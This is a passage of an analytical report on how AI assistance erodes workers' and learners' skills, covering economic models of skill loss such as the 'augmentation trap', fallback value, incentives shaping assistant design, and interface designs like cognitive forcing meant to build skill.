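Researchers should measure help given as well as help received, because the people who used to answer questions may lose the most. If four trainees each ask a senior handler five questions a week, and only one each after an AI tool arrives, each trainee loses four conversations a week and the senior handler loses 16. A survey that measured only help received would show no change for the senior handler. Team-Member Exchange, an established questionnaire about working relationships, covers both directions, with items such as how often teammates ask for help in busy periods.

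Sixteen fewer questions could be a relief or a loss for the senior handler, depending on what the trainees used to ask. The handler has gained time if the questions were about where to find a form. But if trainees were asking how to tell an honest claim from a dishonest one, the handler has stopped teaching and may no longer know what they find difficult. A mentoring diary could distinguish these cases by recording the subject of each conversation as well as its length.

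## When the loss of a skill is a harm

A claims handler who forgets how to look up old weather records has lost a skill, but may be no worse off. To show that AI has harmed someone by making them less skilled, an argument needs four premises:

1. Using the AI lowers the person's unaided skill.
2. The skill still has value.
3. The value lost exceeds the gain from using the AI.
4. The person or firm did not knowingly accept the trade.

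Someone who loses more than they gain is worse off whether or not they chose the trade-off, but they have less cause for complaint if they understood it and chose it.

Mental arithmetic, map reading, polyp detection and code review are good test cases because the argument is much stronger for some than for others. The first premise, that some loss occurs, is uncertain for all four, and the other premises matter only if it is true. Calculators improved pupils' arithmetic, the findings on satellite navigation and polyp detection may have other explanations, and the studies of programmers did not test whether experienced reviewers get worse at reading code.

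### What a skill is still good for

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, give two reasons why it matters when doctors lose a skill. Doctors may need the skill when the AI breaks down, and some skills are worth exercising for their own sake. A skill can also help people earn a living or judge whether the AI is right. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of these four reasons matters.

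| Skill | As a fallback | For judging the AI | In the labour market | As an accomplishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Low, since most people carry a phone | Some, for spotting absurd totals | Very low | Low for most people |
| Map reading | Low in a city, high on a mountain | Some, for noticing a wrong route | Low outside a few jobs | High for some walkers |
| Polyp detection | High, since the doctor has to finish the procedure | High, for dismissing false alarms | High | High for many doctors |
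| Code review | High when a service is down, otherwise moderate | Very high, since this is the job | High | High for some programmers |

Sparrow and Hatherley write that the value of a fallback depends on how likely the AI is to fail, how long the failure would last, how important and urgent the task is, and what alternatives exist. The same skill can therefore be worth keeping in one job and not in another.

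People usually need a skill to judge whether an AI has done the work well. *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (Belshaw, 2026) suggests that this is why AI tends to impress people most outside their own field. Being able to judge the work matters more as AI does more of it. By 2026, AI was generating about three-quarters of new code at Google for engineers to approve (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, *Managing the Human Fallback*, 2026).

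A skill's market value belongs mostly to the worker, who can take the skill to another employer. But that value may fall when AI can do the same work cheaply, so keeping up a skill doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it.

A walker who enjoys finding the way by map loses something even if satellite navigation never fails. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) has a stricter standard for harm. It argues that people should avoid losing the skills that make them autonomous, such as making informed decisions about their own lives, taking part in democracy and making moral judgements. By this standard, people may use a calculator but should not let a chatbot choose whom they date. None of the four test skills clearly qualifies. However, one of the paper's arguments concerns an electromagnetic pulse, which would presumably also disable calculators and navigation systems,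 so that argument seems to support keeping up arithmetic and map reading too.

### What practice costs and what it saves

An invented example shows how to weigh a fallback skill against the gain from AI. Suppose a worker handles 1,000 cases a year with an AI that fails on 2% of them, and the failures are obvious. The worker has to decide those 20 cases alone. They get 90% right with regular practice and 60% without it, so practice adds six correct decisions. But to stay in practice they have to decide 100 other cases by hand, and they get five fewer of these right than the AI would have. Overall, practice leads to one more correct decision a year.

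If the AI failed on only 1% of cases, practice would save three cases and still cost five. In general, practice is worthwhile if

N × f × g > n × d

where N is the number of cases, f the AI's failure rate, g the improvement in unaided success, n the number of practice cases and d the loss on each. Here the two sides are equal at a failure rate of about 1.7%.

The result depends on the example's assumptions. If mistakes on the failed cases were twice as harmful as other mistakes, practice would be worthwhile even at a 1% failure rate. The worker could also practise on old cases, which would take time instead of causing errors. A team of ten could keep one person in practice to handle everyone's failed cases. At a 2% failure rate, that person would save 60 cases a year, and the practice would still cause only five errors.

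Keeping a few practised doctors as backup works only if failures come one at a time. Sparrow and Hatherley warn that hospitals will tend to adopt the same system, because each will feel obliged to use the best one. A fault in it could affect hundreds of thousands of patients at once, far more than those doctors could treat. A second AI could be the backup instead, but Sparrow and Hatherley expect this to be expensive and sometimes impossible.

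For polyp detection, researchers have measured both the possible loss and the gain. Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points in the Polish study, while Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Taking both figures at face value, a clinic would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 43% of procedures. But the gain may be smaller in ordinary practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports detection rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it across about 17,600 procedures. With a gain of 2.2 points, the clinic would need to use AI in more than about 73% of procedures to find more adenomas overall.

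The Polish centres used AI in just over half of colonoscopies, so whether they should have had a net gain depends on which estimate is right. They actually had a net loss. The calculation also combines figures from different patients and assumes that the Polish fall was a real loss of skill. The larger study found no increase in the detection of advanced adenomas, so the benefit of AI, like the Polish loss, may mostly concern small growths.

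### Errors that nobody announces

The 1,000-case example assumes that the worker knows which 20 cases the AI got wrong. If the AI gives a plausible wrong answer instead of breaking down, the worker has to notice the error before their skill is useful.

Suppose that workers notice only a fifth of the 20 errors, whether or not they practise. They then have four cases to correct, and practice saves about one. If practice also raises the share they notice to half, they correct nine cases instead of two or three, and practice saves between six and seven. The value of practice then depends mainly on whether it teaches people to notice errors. Checking can also introduce errors, because a suspicious worker will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. Wrongly changing 1% of the 980 correct answers would lose about ten cases, more than practice saves. The firm may not know the failure rate, because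 it has no record of the errors that workers miss.

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether students notice such errors by giving them an on-screen calculator that added 15% to some answers. For example, it gave the difference between 1994 and 1942 as 60 instead of 52. Only 21% of those who used it on that problem repeated the calculation or corrected the answer, and 7% did so on a harder division problem. When the researchers raised the error to 120% in a second experiment, the figures rose to 61% and 15%. In a third, the chance to win a gift card improved students' scores but did not make them more suspicious.

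Students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to notice the errors, although they used the calculator just as much. This fits the idea that people need some skill to judge a tool, but the test mainly measured understanding of topics such as fractions and probability, not speed at sums. Someone could become slow at mental arithmetic and still recognise an absurd answer. The skill needed to check a tool may therefore differ from the one the tool replaces, so an employer that makes people practise the replaced skill may be wasting their time.

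### Which workers a firm would keep in practice

Singh and colleagues use an economic model to work out which workers a profit-seeking firm would keep involved in AI-assisted work. They distinguish an AI's capability (how much it gets right when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). The model covers workers who get less right than the AI does. Involving them lowers output now but leaves them more skilled later than if the AI had done everything.

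Let s be the worker's skill, α the AI's capability, π the chance that it fails, and h the worker's involvement, from 0 (the AI does everything when it works) to 1. From one period to the next, the worker's skill changes by

(α − s) × (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ]

where φ is the rate at which people learn and γ the rate at which unused skill fades. Skill stays the same when h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ). With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, values from the paper's illustrations, this means an involvement of 75% if the AI fails 20% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, workers take over less often, so the firm has to involve them more in its routine work to preserve their skill.

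If workers can't change jobs, the firm values their skill only as a fallback. It gains most by involving the least skilled workers, because they are furthest from being able to take over from the AI. Improving their skill also adds least to the wage bill, because wages rise more and more steeply with skill. The firm stops once they are skilled enough to take over. It invests less if it expects the AI to become more reliable, but the AI's future capability makes no difference, because the firm needs the fallback only when the AI isn't working.

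The pattern can reverse if workers can move between two firms that pay the same wage for the same skill. Each firm can then attract workers by offering jobs that teach them more. This favours people just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output only a little and extra skill raises their future wages the most. The firms may therefore involve the more skilled workers and leave the least skilled with little to do. Singh and colleagues prove this only for the last of the model's two periods and for workers fairly close to the AI's level.

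Mobility can also discourage firms from investing in workers' skills, because workers can take those skills to another firm. Singh and colleagues show that this happens when workers pay little attention to what they will learn in a job. In one of their numerical examples, a firm that does not involve its workers at all, and so builds no skill, earns more per worker than a firm that involves them fully (7.73 against 7.47).

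When workers can move, firms may involve them most if the AI is moderately reliable. This result assumes that people learn both by working with a functioning AI and by taking over when it fails, so they learn fastest when both happen often. In the paper's illustration, involvement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Few firms would leave work to such an AI. The tools they do use are far more reliable, and the illustration implies that improving them further would reduce workers' involvement. The peak weakens or disappears if people learn from only one of these experiences.

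The model leaves out errors that the AI makes without any sign of failure. In the model, workers take over when the AI stops but never improve its output while it is running, so their skill has no value for checking that output. The paper opens with the example of code review, which is mostly checking, so the model probably understates the value of a reviewer's skill.

### Whether anyone accepted the trade

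Belshaw defines "unlearning" as deskilling in which a person chooses to lose a skill that no longer has any value to them. This describes most adults who have stopped doing long division, but not a programmer who loses a skill because their employer requires them to use AI, especially if they later need that skill to find another job.

It is hard for people to knowingly accept a loss they haven't noticed, and they are often poor judges of their own decline. Even knowing about the loss may not be enough. The chess players who had a button for the best move accepted the trade each time they pressed it, yet many would prefer not to have the button in future.

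The Polish doctors and their employers could not have knowingly accepted a loss of skill in 2021, because nobody had yet measured one in colonoscopy. Patients were most at risk, but they did not have to give consent because colonoscopy was routine care with or without AI. The fourth premise should therefore cover anyone who bears the loss, not only the worker and the firm.

Clients can rarely tell whether a firm has kept its people in practice. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) concludes from an economic model that making more insurance available for AI errors would not help clients identify firms that have done so, unless insurers inspect how those firms' staff work with the AI.

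### The case for letting skills go

Keeping up a skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. People have also gained a great deal by relying on others for most skills. Bownds (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on the example of the pencil, which nobody can make alone because it takes the skills of foresters, miners, chemists and others. Few people think this dependence has harmed them. Sparrow and Hatherley add that AI will presumably become more reliable, so each generation of doctors will have less need for the skills it lacks.

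Losing one skill also doesn't necessarily make a person less capable in general. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) expect people to lose the particular skills they hand over completely, but think that basic abilities such as working memory and attention may be more resilient. Their main evidence is that training on mental tasks rarely improves these abilities. That evidence is indirect, because an ability that training hardly improves could still decline through disuse. They also leave open what effects decades of AI use, or use in early childhood, might have.

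The pencil example is a weaker defence of AI than it looks, because although no one person can make a pencil, the foresters and chemists still know their own parts of the work. Sparrow and Hatherley distinguish between one doctor losing a skill and everyone in the profession losing it. If AI took over polyp detection everywhere, there might eventually be no human specialists left to consult.

A skill that seems dispensable may also help people learn a more advanced one. *The Language of Numbers* explains that pupils who can do basic arithmetic automatically have more working memory for interpreting a problem, choosing a method and judging whether the answer is reasonable. *What the Science of Learning Teaches Us About Arithmetic Fluency* treats memorisation and thinking strategies as complementary. A pupil who never learned arithmetic because a calculator was always available might therefore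 find it harder to learn what the calculator can't do. The classroom studies in which calculators improved problem-solving don't refute this, because the pupils were usually learning arithmetic as well.

This reply supports teaching a skill more than it supports making experts keep practising it. An experienced programmer who seldom writes routine code may still review it well, having learned from years of writing it, but a beginner who starts by reviewing AI-written code has not had that practice. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers with AI help fell furthest behind on finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs.

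## Why assistants are rarely designed for these outcomes

A software company could give beginners more practice by having them review code before they see the AI's comments. Each review would take longer, and nobody would see any benefit that week. This delay between the extra effort and the benefit affects the firms that buy assistants, the people who use them and the companies that train the models.

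### Results that arrive late

An insurer knows how long a claim took as soon as it pays, but may take years to discover that a claims handler can no longer spot a fraudulent one. By then the handler may have changed jobs and the vendor may have updated the AI tool several times, so the cause would be hard to establish.

Firms can't get an earlier warning from output figures. Caosun and Aral point out in *The Augmentation Trap* (2026) that AI raises output at first wherever it is worth adopting, whether or not the firm gains in the long run. They recommend testing workers without AI from time to time and asking them to explain their reasoning. Wang and Baiocchi's review found that researchers, too, have mostly looked at short-term results.

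The delay is only part of the explanation. Where work is easy to score, a firm could find out whether its staff were losing skill by giving them two unaided two-hour tests a year, which would take up about 0.2% of a full-time job. Since testing would take so little time, many firms probably don't do it because they have little reason to want the results.

### What users and buyers ask for

In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, most people with a chatbot used it mainly to get answers, which was reasonable because they were paid a flat fee. But even the chess players, who were training to improve, asked for more tips over the weeks. A company whose assistant made people try a problem before helping would risk losing users to a competitor whose assistant helped right away.

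Employers add to the pressure. Eric So, a professor quoted by MIT Sloan, describes a constant pressure on workers to hand over more of their thinking to AI to be efficient, which he calls "AI gravity." This is one professor's description, but it fits workplaces where managers count finished cases.

The people who choose workplace software are often not the ones who use it. Caosun and Aral argue that procurement departments and vendor demonstrations favour tools that do most of the work themselves, because a short trial shows the extra output but not the effect on skill. They cite Zuboff's 1988 observation that organisations consistently chose to automate work even when the same system could have kept workers better informed. They also cite Acemoglu and colleagues, who conclude that the market supplies too little "pro-worker" AI. The argument is plausible, but it would be stronger with evidence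 of how companies compare AI assistants today.

### Training on immediate approval

Developers commonly train chatbots partly on people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Suppose a trainee claims handler asks an AI assistant whether a policy covers food spoiled in a power cut. The assistant could say yes and quote the clause, or it could point out two clauses and ask the trainee which one applies. Most raters would probably prefer the first answer, and for many users they would be right. Even a rater who cared about teaching would have to guess which answer was better, because raters see only a single exchange and not how the trainee does a month later. The ratings also leave out the view of the colleague the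 trainee would otherwise have asked.

Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests, but those checks cover only the output.

Liu and colleagues call current assistants short-sighted collaborators. They argue that a good mentor sometimes holds back help, while assistants give instant, complete answers and hardly ever refuse except for safety reasons. Their experiments measured how this kind of help affects people, so they don't show how training led assistants to give it.

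Training also does not completely determine how an assistant behaves. In the Turkish school experiment, instructions were enough to make the tutor give hints. Giving full answers is therefore a default that an employer or software company can change.

Training a model to improve people's skills would be much harder. A developer would have to test the same users later without the assistant and work out which of perhaps hundreds of exchanges had helped them. Buçinca and colleagues made an early attempt at a smaller version of this, using reinforcement learning.

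### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral use an economic model to show that a manager may choose to use AI in a way that harms workers, even if the manager knows exactly how much skill they will lose. In the model, a worker's output is

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where u is AI use, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of the work), and S is the worker's skill, which equals their output without AI. The first term is what the worker produces alone, and the second is what they produce with AI. α is the part of the AI's contribution that is the same for every user, and β is how much the user's skill adds to it. γ makes each further increase in use less valuable, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

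Skill changes each year by

κM(1 − u) − κS

where M is the worker's maximum skill and κ is how fast people learn and forget. Someone who always does half of their work with AI ends up with half of their maximum skill.

For example, suppose α, β, γ and M all equal 1 and κ is 0.3. The worker starts at maximum skill, so output without AI is 1 a year. Because β is 1, output with AI simplifies to S + u − u².

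Suppose the manager discounts future output at 10% a year, so output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today. Using slightly more AI raises output immediately, at a rate of 1 − 2u, but reduces skill at a rate of 0.3 a year. A unit of skill is worth 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5 to the manager, because its benefit fades at 30% a year and the manager discounts what remains. The manager therefore values the lost skill at 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, and increases AI use until the immediate gain falls to that level. Setting 1 − 2u = 0.75 gives u = 0.125, or an eighth of the work.

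| Time since AI arrived | Skill | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.109 |
| 3 years | 0.926 | 1.035 |
| 7 years | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| 15 years | 0.876 | 0.986 |
| Long run | 0.875 | 0.984 |

For almost seven years, the worker produces more than they would have without AI. After that, they produce slightly less for as long as the arrangement lasts. In total, the manager gains 0.16, equivalent to about eight weeks of output without AI. A worker who discounts the same path at 3% a year loses 0.14, because the later losses count for more to the worker than to the manager. Caosun and Aral call this the "augmentation trap", in which somebody else's decision about AI leaves a worker worse off than without AI. Warning the manager about the loss of skill would not help, because the manager has already taken it into account.

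The loss depends heavily on how impatient the manager is. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 33% for a manager who expects to stay about three years. The next table applies their formulas to three possible decision-makers. The last column gives the gain or loss to a worker who discounts at 3%, measured in years of output without AI.

| Who decides | AI use | Long-run skill | Long-run output | Value to the worker |
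|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager discounting at 33% | 0.262 | 0.738 | 0.931 | −1.49 |
| Manager discounting at 10% | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.984 | −0.14 |
| The worker, discounting at 3% | 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.998 | +0.07 |

The worker loses about 0.4% of the total value of their work under the more patient manager and about 4.5% under the impatient one. A worker free to decide would still use some AI, but about a third as much as the patient manager would choose.

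In these figures, the worker receives the full value of their output. But an employer might keep much of the early gain, while the worker takes the lower skill to their next job. If the next employer paid only for unaided skill, the worker's pay would eventually be 12.5% lower, even though output had fallen by less than 2%.

The chess players decided for themselves when to ask for tips, and many would rather not have had the option. This is a problem for the model, which also implies that people who decide for themselves never fall into the trap, because they could always choose not to use AI.

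### Changing the assumptions

In the model, people learn nothing from working with AI. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that this excludes tools that build skill. Evidence from the customer support agents who worked faster during outages suggests that such tools exist.

These results depend on the assumption that work done with AI teaches nothing. Suppose instead that it taught a fifth as much as work done alone. The manager who discounts at 10% would then raise AI use from 12.5% to 20%, and output would settle at 1, with no long-run loss. But skill would settle at 0.84, below the 0.875 reached when AI taught nothing, because the extra AI use would lower skill by more than the teaching raised it. In this case, skill ends up above 0.875 only if work with AI teaches more than two-thirds as much as work alone. Making a tool slightly more educational could therefore leave people less skilled if their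 employer responds by using it more.

The model also assumes that skill falls in proportion to AI use, which is probably too pessimistic when use is light. A surgeon who operates four days a week instead of five is unlikely to become 20% worse. If the long-run loss were the square of AI use, so that using AI for 10% of the work reduced skill by only 1%, the same manager would use it for 29% of the work. Output would settle at about 1.12 and skill at 0.92. The trap disappears in this version, so the model's conclusion depends a good deal on how much practice people need to keep a skill. The studies of experienced workers are too few and too uncertain to establish how much they need.

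The model assumes that AI never improves, which is hard to reconcile with recent progress. In the worked case, output settles above its original level when α is above 1.25. With α at 1.5, the manager would use AI for 37.5% of the work and output would settle at 1.05, but skill would fall to 0.625. Better AI can therefore eliminate the loss of output while increasing the loss of skill. Workers would then be less prepared if the AI failed or they moved to a job without it.

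Improving an AI does not guarantee higher output either. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose how much effort to make. If an AI produces better work when it succeeds but fails as often as before, people may reduce their effort so much that average output falls. In another version of the model, less effort leads to less skill, and more assistance can lower output in the long run. These results hold only under certain conditions, which depend on how quickly the gains from extra effort shrink and how strongly assistance affects skill.

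*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior staff, senior staff and an AI. Juniors can become experts only by practising on tasks the AI does not yet cover, and the AI takes over more of these each year. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it begins to run short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Catrinescu has no measured rate for how fast AI absorbs expert judgement, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The model does show how a firm could go years without losing output and then be unable to fix the shortage quickly, because training senior staff takes time.

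The model also includes only one kind of skill. Caosun and Aral note that a programmer who delegates routine code may become worse at writing it but better at designing systems or judging the AI's output. In the worked case, a new skill that added just 1.6% to output would cancel the long-run loss. But a new skill can't always replace a lost one, so it might not help a doctor who has to finish a procedure when the AI stops working.

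Finally, the worked case sets β at 1, so AI benefits workers of all skill levels equally. If β is lower, less skilled workers benefit more and rely on AI more. In one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, those who start below a third of their potential eventually lose all their skill, while the rest reach their full potential. The call centre evidence counts against such an extreme result. Novices there gained most from the assistant, as they would with a low β, yet agents still seem to have learned from it.

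### Skills that workers can take elsewhere

The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that firms in a competitive labour market will not pay for general training, which teaches skills that other employers also value. Suppose an insurer loses $5,000 in output by letting a trainee check claims by hand for a year, and the experience makes the trainee worth $8,000 more to any insurer over the following years. Competitors will offer the trainee that extra $8,000. The first insurer must match the offer or lose the trainee, so it never recovers its $5,000.

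Becker concluded that the trainee would pay for the training, since accepting $5,000 less during the training year would still leave them $3,000 ahead. Firms provide too little general training when something prevents this bargain, for example if trainees can't afford the pay cut or can't tell whether the employer will teach them. The second obstacle is likely to be common with AI tools, because job applicants can rarely see whether the software shows its answer before or after employees have tried the task themselves.

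When changing jobs is difficult, firms can keep some of the return on training, which gives them a reason to provide it. Caosun and Aral, drawing on work by Acemoglu and Pischke, point out that the same difficulty gives workers less reason to protect their skills. An engineer in a city with many employers has more reason to resist a way of working that erodes their ability to code than an engineer in a company town.

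Caosun and Aral represent this by adding a value that skill has for the worker but that the firm ignores, which can come from other employers or personal projects. In the worked case, this outside value can create a trap even if the worker is no more patient than the manager. If both discount at 10%, the worker loses overall once the outside value of a unit of skill exceeds about a sixth of what that unit adds to output on the job.

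Workers can push back by choosing jobs that teach them more. In Singh and colleagues' model of firms that keep workers in practice as a fallback, competition for staff can lead employers to offer such jobs. But this only works if workers can choose between jobs, and many beginners currently have little choice. Catrinescu reports that entry-level postings on Indeed were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while postings for senior staff were 14.7% higher. About 42% of recent American graduates were underemployed in the second quarter. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed, but whatever the cause, a graduate with only one offer can't realistically turn it down over how the employer uses AI.

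Some of the loss falls on people other than the firm and the worker. Programmers used to ask more than 200,000 new questions a month on the public forum Stack Overflow, according to Catrinescu, but asked only about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models and sped up after ChatGPT appeared. Each programmer who asks a chatbot instead may save time, but other programmers can no longer read the answer. No employer has much reason to take this loss into account.

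### Whether designers lack a method

Designers may neglect these outcomes simply because they don't know how to improve them reliably. Explaining an AI's advice has generally failed to prevent overreliance, and pupils learned no more from the AI tutor tested in Turkey, which withheld answers, than from their books. A company could reasonably decline to slow its users down for such an uncertain benefit.

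In a chess training programme, withholding the best move until players had tried to find it was an easy change that worked. But the programme's whole purpose was improvement. At work, making people try first usually takes extra time, and Caosun and Aral expect most designs that keep workers' judgement involved to reduce output in the short run. Impatient managers would therefore be reluctant to adopt even a method they knew worked.

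For office work, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) suggests supporting people's thinking at the start of a task, when they set goals and decide how to divide up the work. Based on a review of earlier research, it concludes that this may be an effective way to keep people engaged. People can be engaged in a task without learning much from it, so the suggestion still needs a test of people's skill without AI.

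Weak incentives can cause a shortage of methods, because companies have little reason to fund research on designing for these outcomes if customers do not ask for them.

Caosun and Aral propose an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. A firm would randomly assign managers either to receive short-term bonuses or to be judged on results over several years. Caosun and Aral predict that the managers with short-term bonuses would use AI more heavily and that their workers would lose more skill, but only where AI use is close to causing a long-run loss. If the managers judged on long-term results used AI differently and their workers kept more skill, incentives would be part of the problem. If those managers tried to protect skill and failed, the more likely obstacle would be the lack of a reliable method.

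### What OpenAI says it wants

At least one leading developer now includes users' capability among its published aims. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced changes to the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

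In the new text, OpenAI also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks it to consider how users might respond after thinking more deliberately (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A user might recognise, for example, that a choice that seems harder now would better serve their deeper commitments.

But OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model may raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but should leave the decision to them. This protects one part of the user's agency, but may do little for their skill. An assistant that follows this guidance might remind a chess player that they would learn more by trying first, and then reveal the move if they still asked for it. At least one player in the experiment already knew that trying first would teach them more, so a reminder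 might not have changed much.

It is also unclear how much the aim will affect workplace software. OpenAI lets companies that build products on its models direct how those products behave, within limits it sets. An insurer could presumably still instruct a claims assistant to give complete answers as fast as possible.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Newsroom America reports that the company is exploring new training methods and has promised to share results. A developer can check from a conversation, even one with a simulated user, whether its model encouraged someone to think for themselves. To find out whether people became more capable, it has to test real users without the assistant, so OpenAI's results will be more useful for judging skill if they include such tests.

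Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which Anthropic's fellowship programme supported, tested people this way, but only in a single session. A developer could measure its own effect on users by giving similar tests to a sample of volunteers over several months and comparing them with people who agreed to work without the assistant or with a version that made them try first.

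## Assistance designed to build skill and preserve agency

Designers who want people to keep thinking can change when the AI's answer appears, how much of it appears, or what the explanation covers. The table shows how six such designs would work for a claims handler deciding whether an insurer should pay for spoiled food.

| Design | What the handler sees | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The AI's answer, but only after entering their own | The handler works through the claim and can compare the two answers |
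| Explanation only | "The power was off for two hours", with no advice to pay or refuse | The handler has to work out what the fact implies |
| Help on request | A button that reveals the AI's answer | The handler can try alone before looking |
| Evidence for and against | Facts that support or undermine whatever the handler proposes | The handler tests their own idea instead of judging the AI's |
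| Hints before answers | A pointer to the relevant clause, then a stronger hint | The handler gets just enough help to continue |
| Contrastive explanation | Why the AI would refuse a claim that most handlers would pay | The explanation deals with the handler's likely mistake |

Researchers have tested whether several of these designs stop people from accepting bad advice, but fewer experiments have tested whether the designs make people better at the task when they work without AI.

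### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt quick, automatic decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the standard designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to either make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

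When the AI was wrong, people chose its ingredient 64% of the time with the standard designs and 48% with forcing. Forcing also raised the share of right answers on those questions from 8% to 27%, although people without AI got 49% right. But across all questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%), so people must have lost most of what they gained on the AI's errors by doing worse when it was right.

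De Jong cites this experiment as evidence that forcing helps people high in need for cognition most. That holds for the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the success rate from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait, but only from 3% to 6% among people low in it, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. But the two groups improved about equally at picking out the ingredient.

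Forcing does not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence in which three forcing designs failed to make people less swayed by the AI. This was particularly true of people low in need for cognition, who are less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. De Jong's earlier experiment suggests one reason, which is that forcing prompts people to think but doesn't give them the knowledge they need. People in that experiment engaged with the forcing when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI.

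Showing an explanation without a recommendation gives people some knowledge but leaves them to reach the decision themselves. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people learned from explanations alone but not from explanations that came with a recommendation. The AI was always right, so the experiment did not test the effect of misleading explanations.

### Evidence for and against a person's own idea

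In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the AI's recommendation causes much of the trouble, because people fixate on it and look for reasons to accept it. Miller contrasts an imaginary friend called Bluster, who always says what to do and why, with another called Prudence, who asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it.

Decision support modelled on Prudence would let a doctor enter each disease they suspect and see which findings fit it and which do not. Miller bases this on research showing that experts often decide by thinking of a few likely explanations and checking each against the evidence. The doctor also keeps control over which possibilities to examine. But a doctor who never thinks of the right diagnosis will gain little from evidence about wrong ones, so Miller would let the software help narrow down the options.

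Miller recommends the design for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person has time to explore. It would suit a disputed claim for a burnt-down house better than a routine claim for a spoiled freezer. When Miller described the two friends to an audience of more than 100, only three preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence about what people would choose at the end of a long shift, and the paper doesn't test the design.

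Miller also warns against designs that try to suppress intuition, citing a gastroenterology study in which intuitive diagnosis was more accurate than working through hypotheses systematically. An experienced doctor who has to justify every step may therefore become slower without becoming more accurate.

### Choosing the support for each person and case

In 2024, Buçinca and colleagues made an early attempt to have software choose between designs, because they thought no single design was best for every person and every case. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which action to take in each situation.

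In the task, people read about a fictitious person and decided which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. For example, someone who wants to become more flexible should do pilates or yoga rather than running or rope skipping. An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, chose the correct answers. Each answer depended on one of four concepts, which were the person's goal, the intensity of the exercise, its safety, and a medical condition.

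For every question, the software could offer one of four kinds of support:

- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation

It chose based on which of the four concepts the question tested, whether the person's need for cognition was low or high, whether they had done well on that concept so far, whether they had done well on three unaided questions at the start, and whether the AI's suggestion was correct. Together, these five facts give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible situations, or "states".

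The reward combined two results:

reward = (1 − w) × accuracy now + w × later unaided accuracy

Accuracy now is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not. Later unaided accuracy is 1 if they correctly answer a later question about the same concept without help and 0 if not. The weight w sets how much learning counts. When w is 0, the reward depends only on the present answer, and when w is 1, it depends only on the later one. If w is 0.5 and a person gets the present question right but the later one wrong, the reward is 0.5.

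The software needed examples to learn which support earned the most reward. To collect them, Buçinca and colleagues had 142 people answer 33 questions each, with unaided tests before, between and after two assisted rounds of 12 questions. In each round, the researchers assigned a kind of support to each concept largely at random. After the tests, they could credit each instance of support with the person's later correct answers.

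They analysed these records with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward from each kind of support in each state. Suppose the entry for "explanation only" in some state is 0.60, and the next person to get that support in that state answers correctly, which earns a reward of 1. If the software moves entries a tenth of the way towards each new result, the entry becomes 0.64. When learning was the goal, the software also added the expected reward from the questions that followed. After 200 passes through the data, it picked the support with the highest entry in each state. This list of choices is called a policy.

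The policy for accuracy mostly showed a recommendation when the AI was right and withheld help when it was wrong. The policy for learning depended more on the person. For people low in need for cognition, it favoured explanations without recommendations. People high in need for cognition seemed to do well with both a recommendation and an explanation, probably because they would think the problem through anyway.

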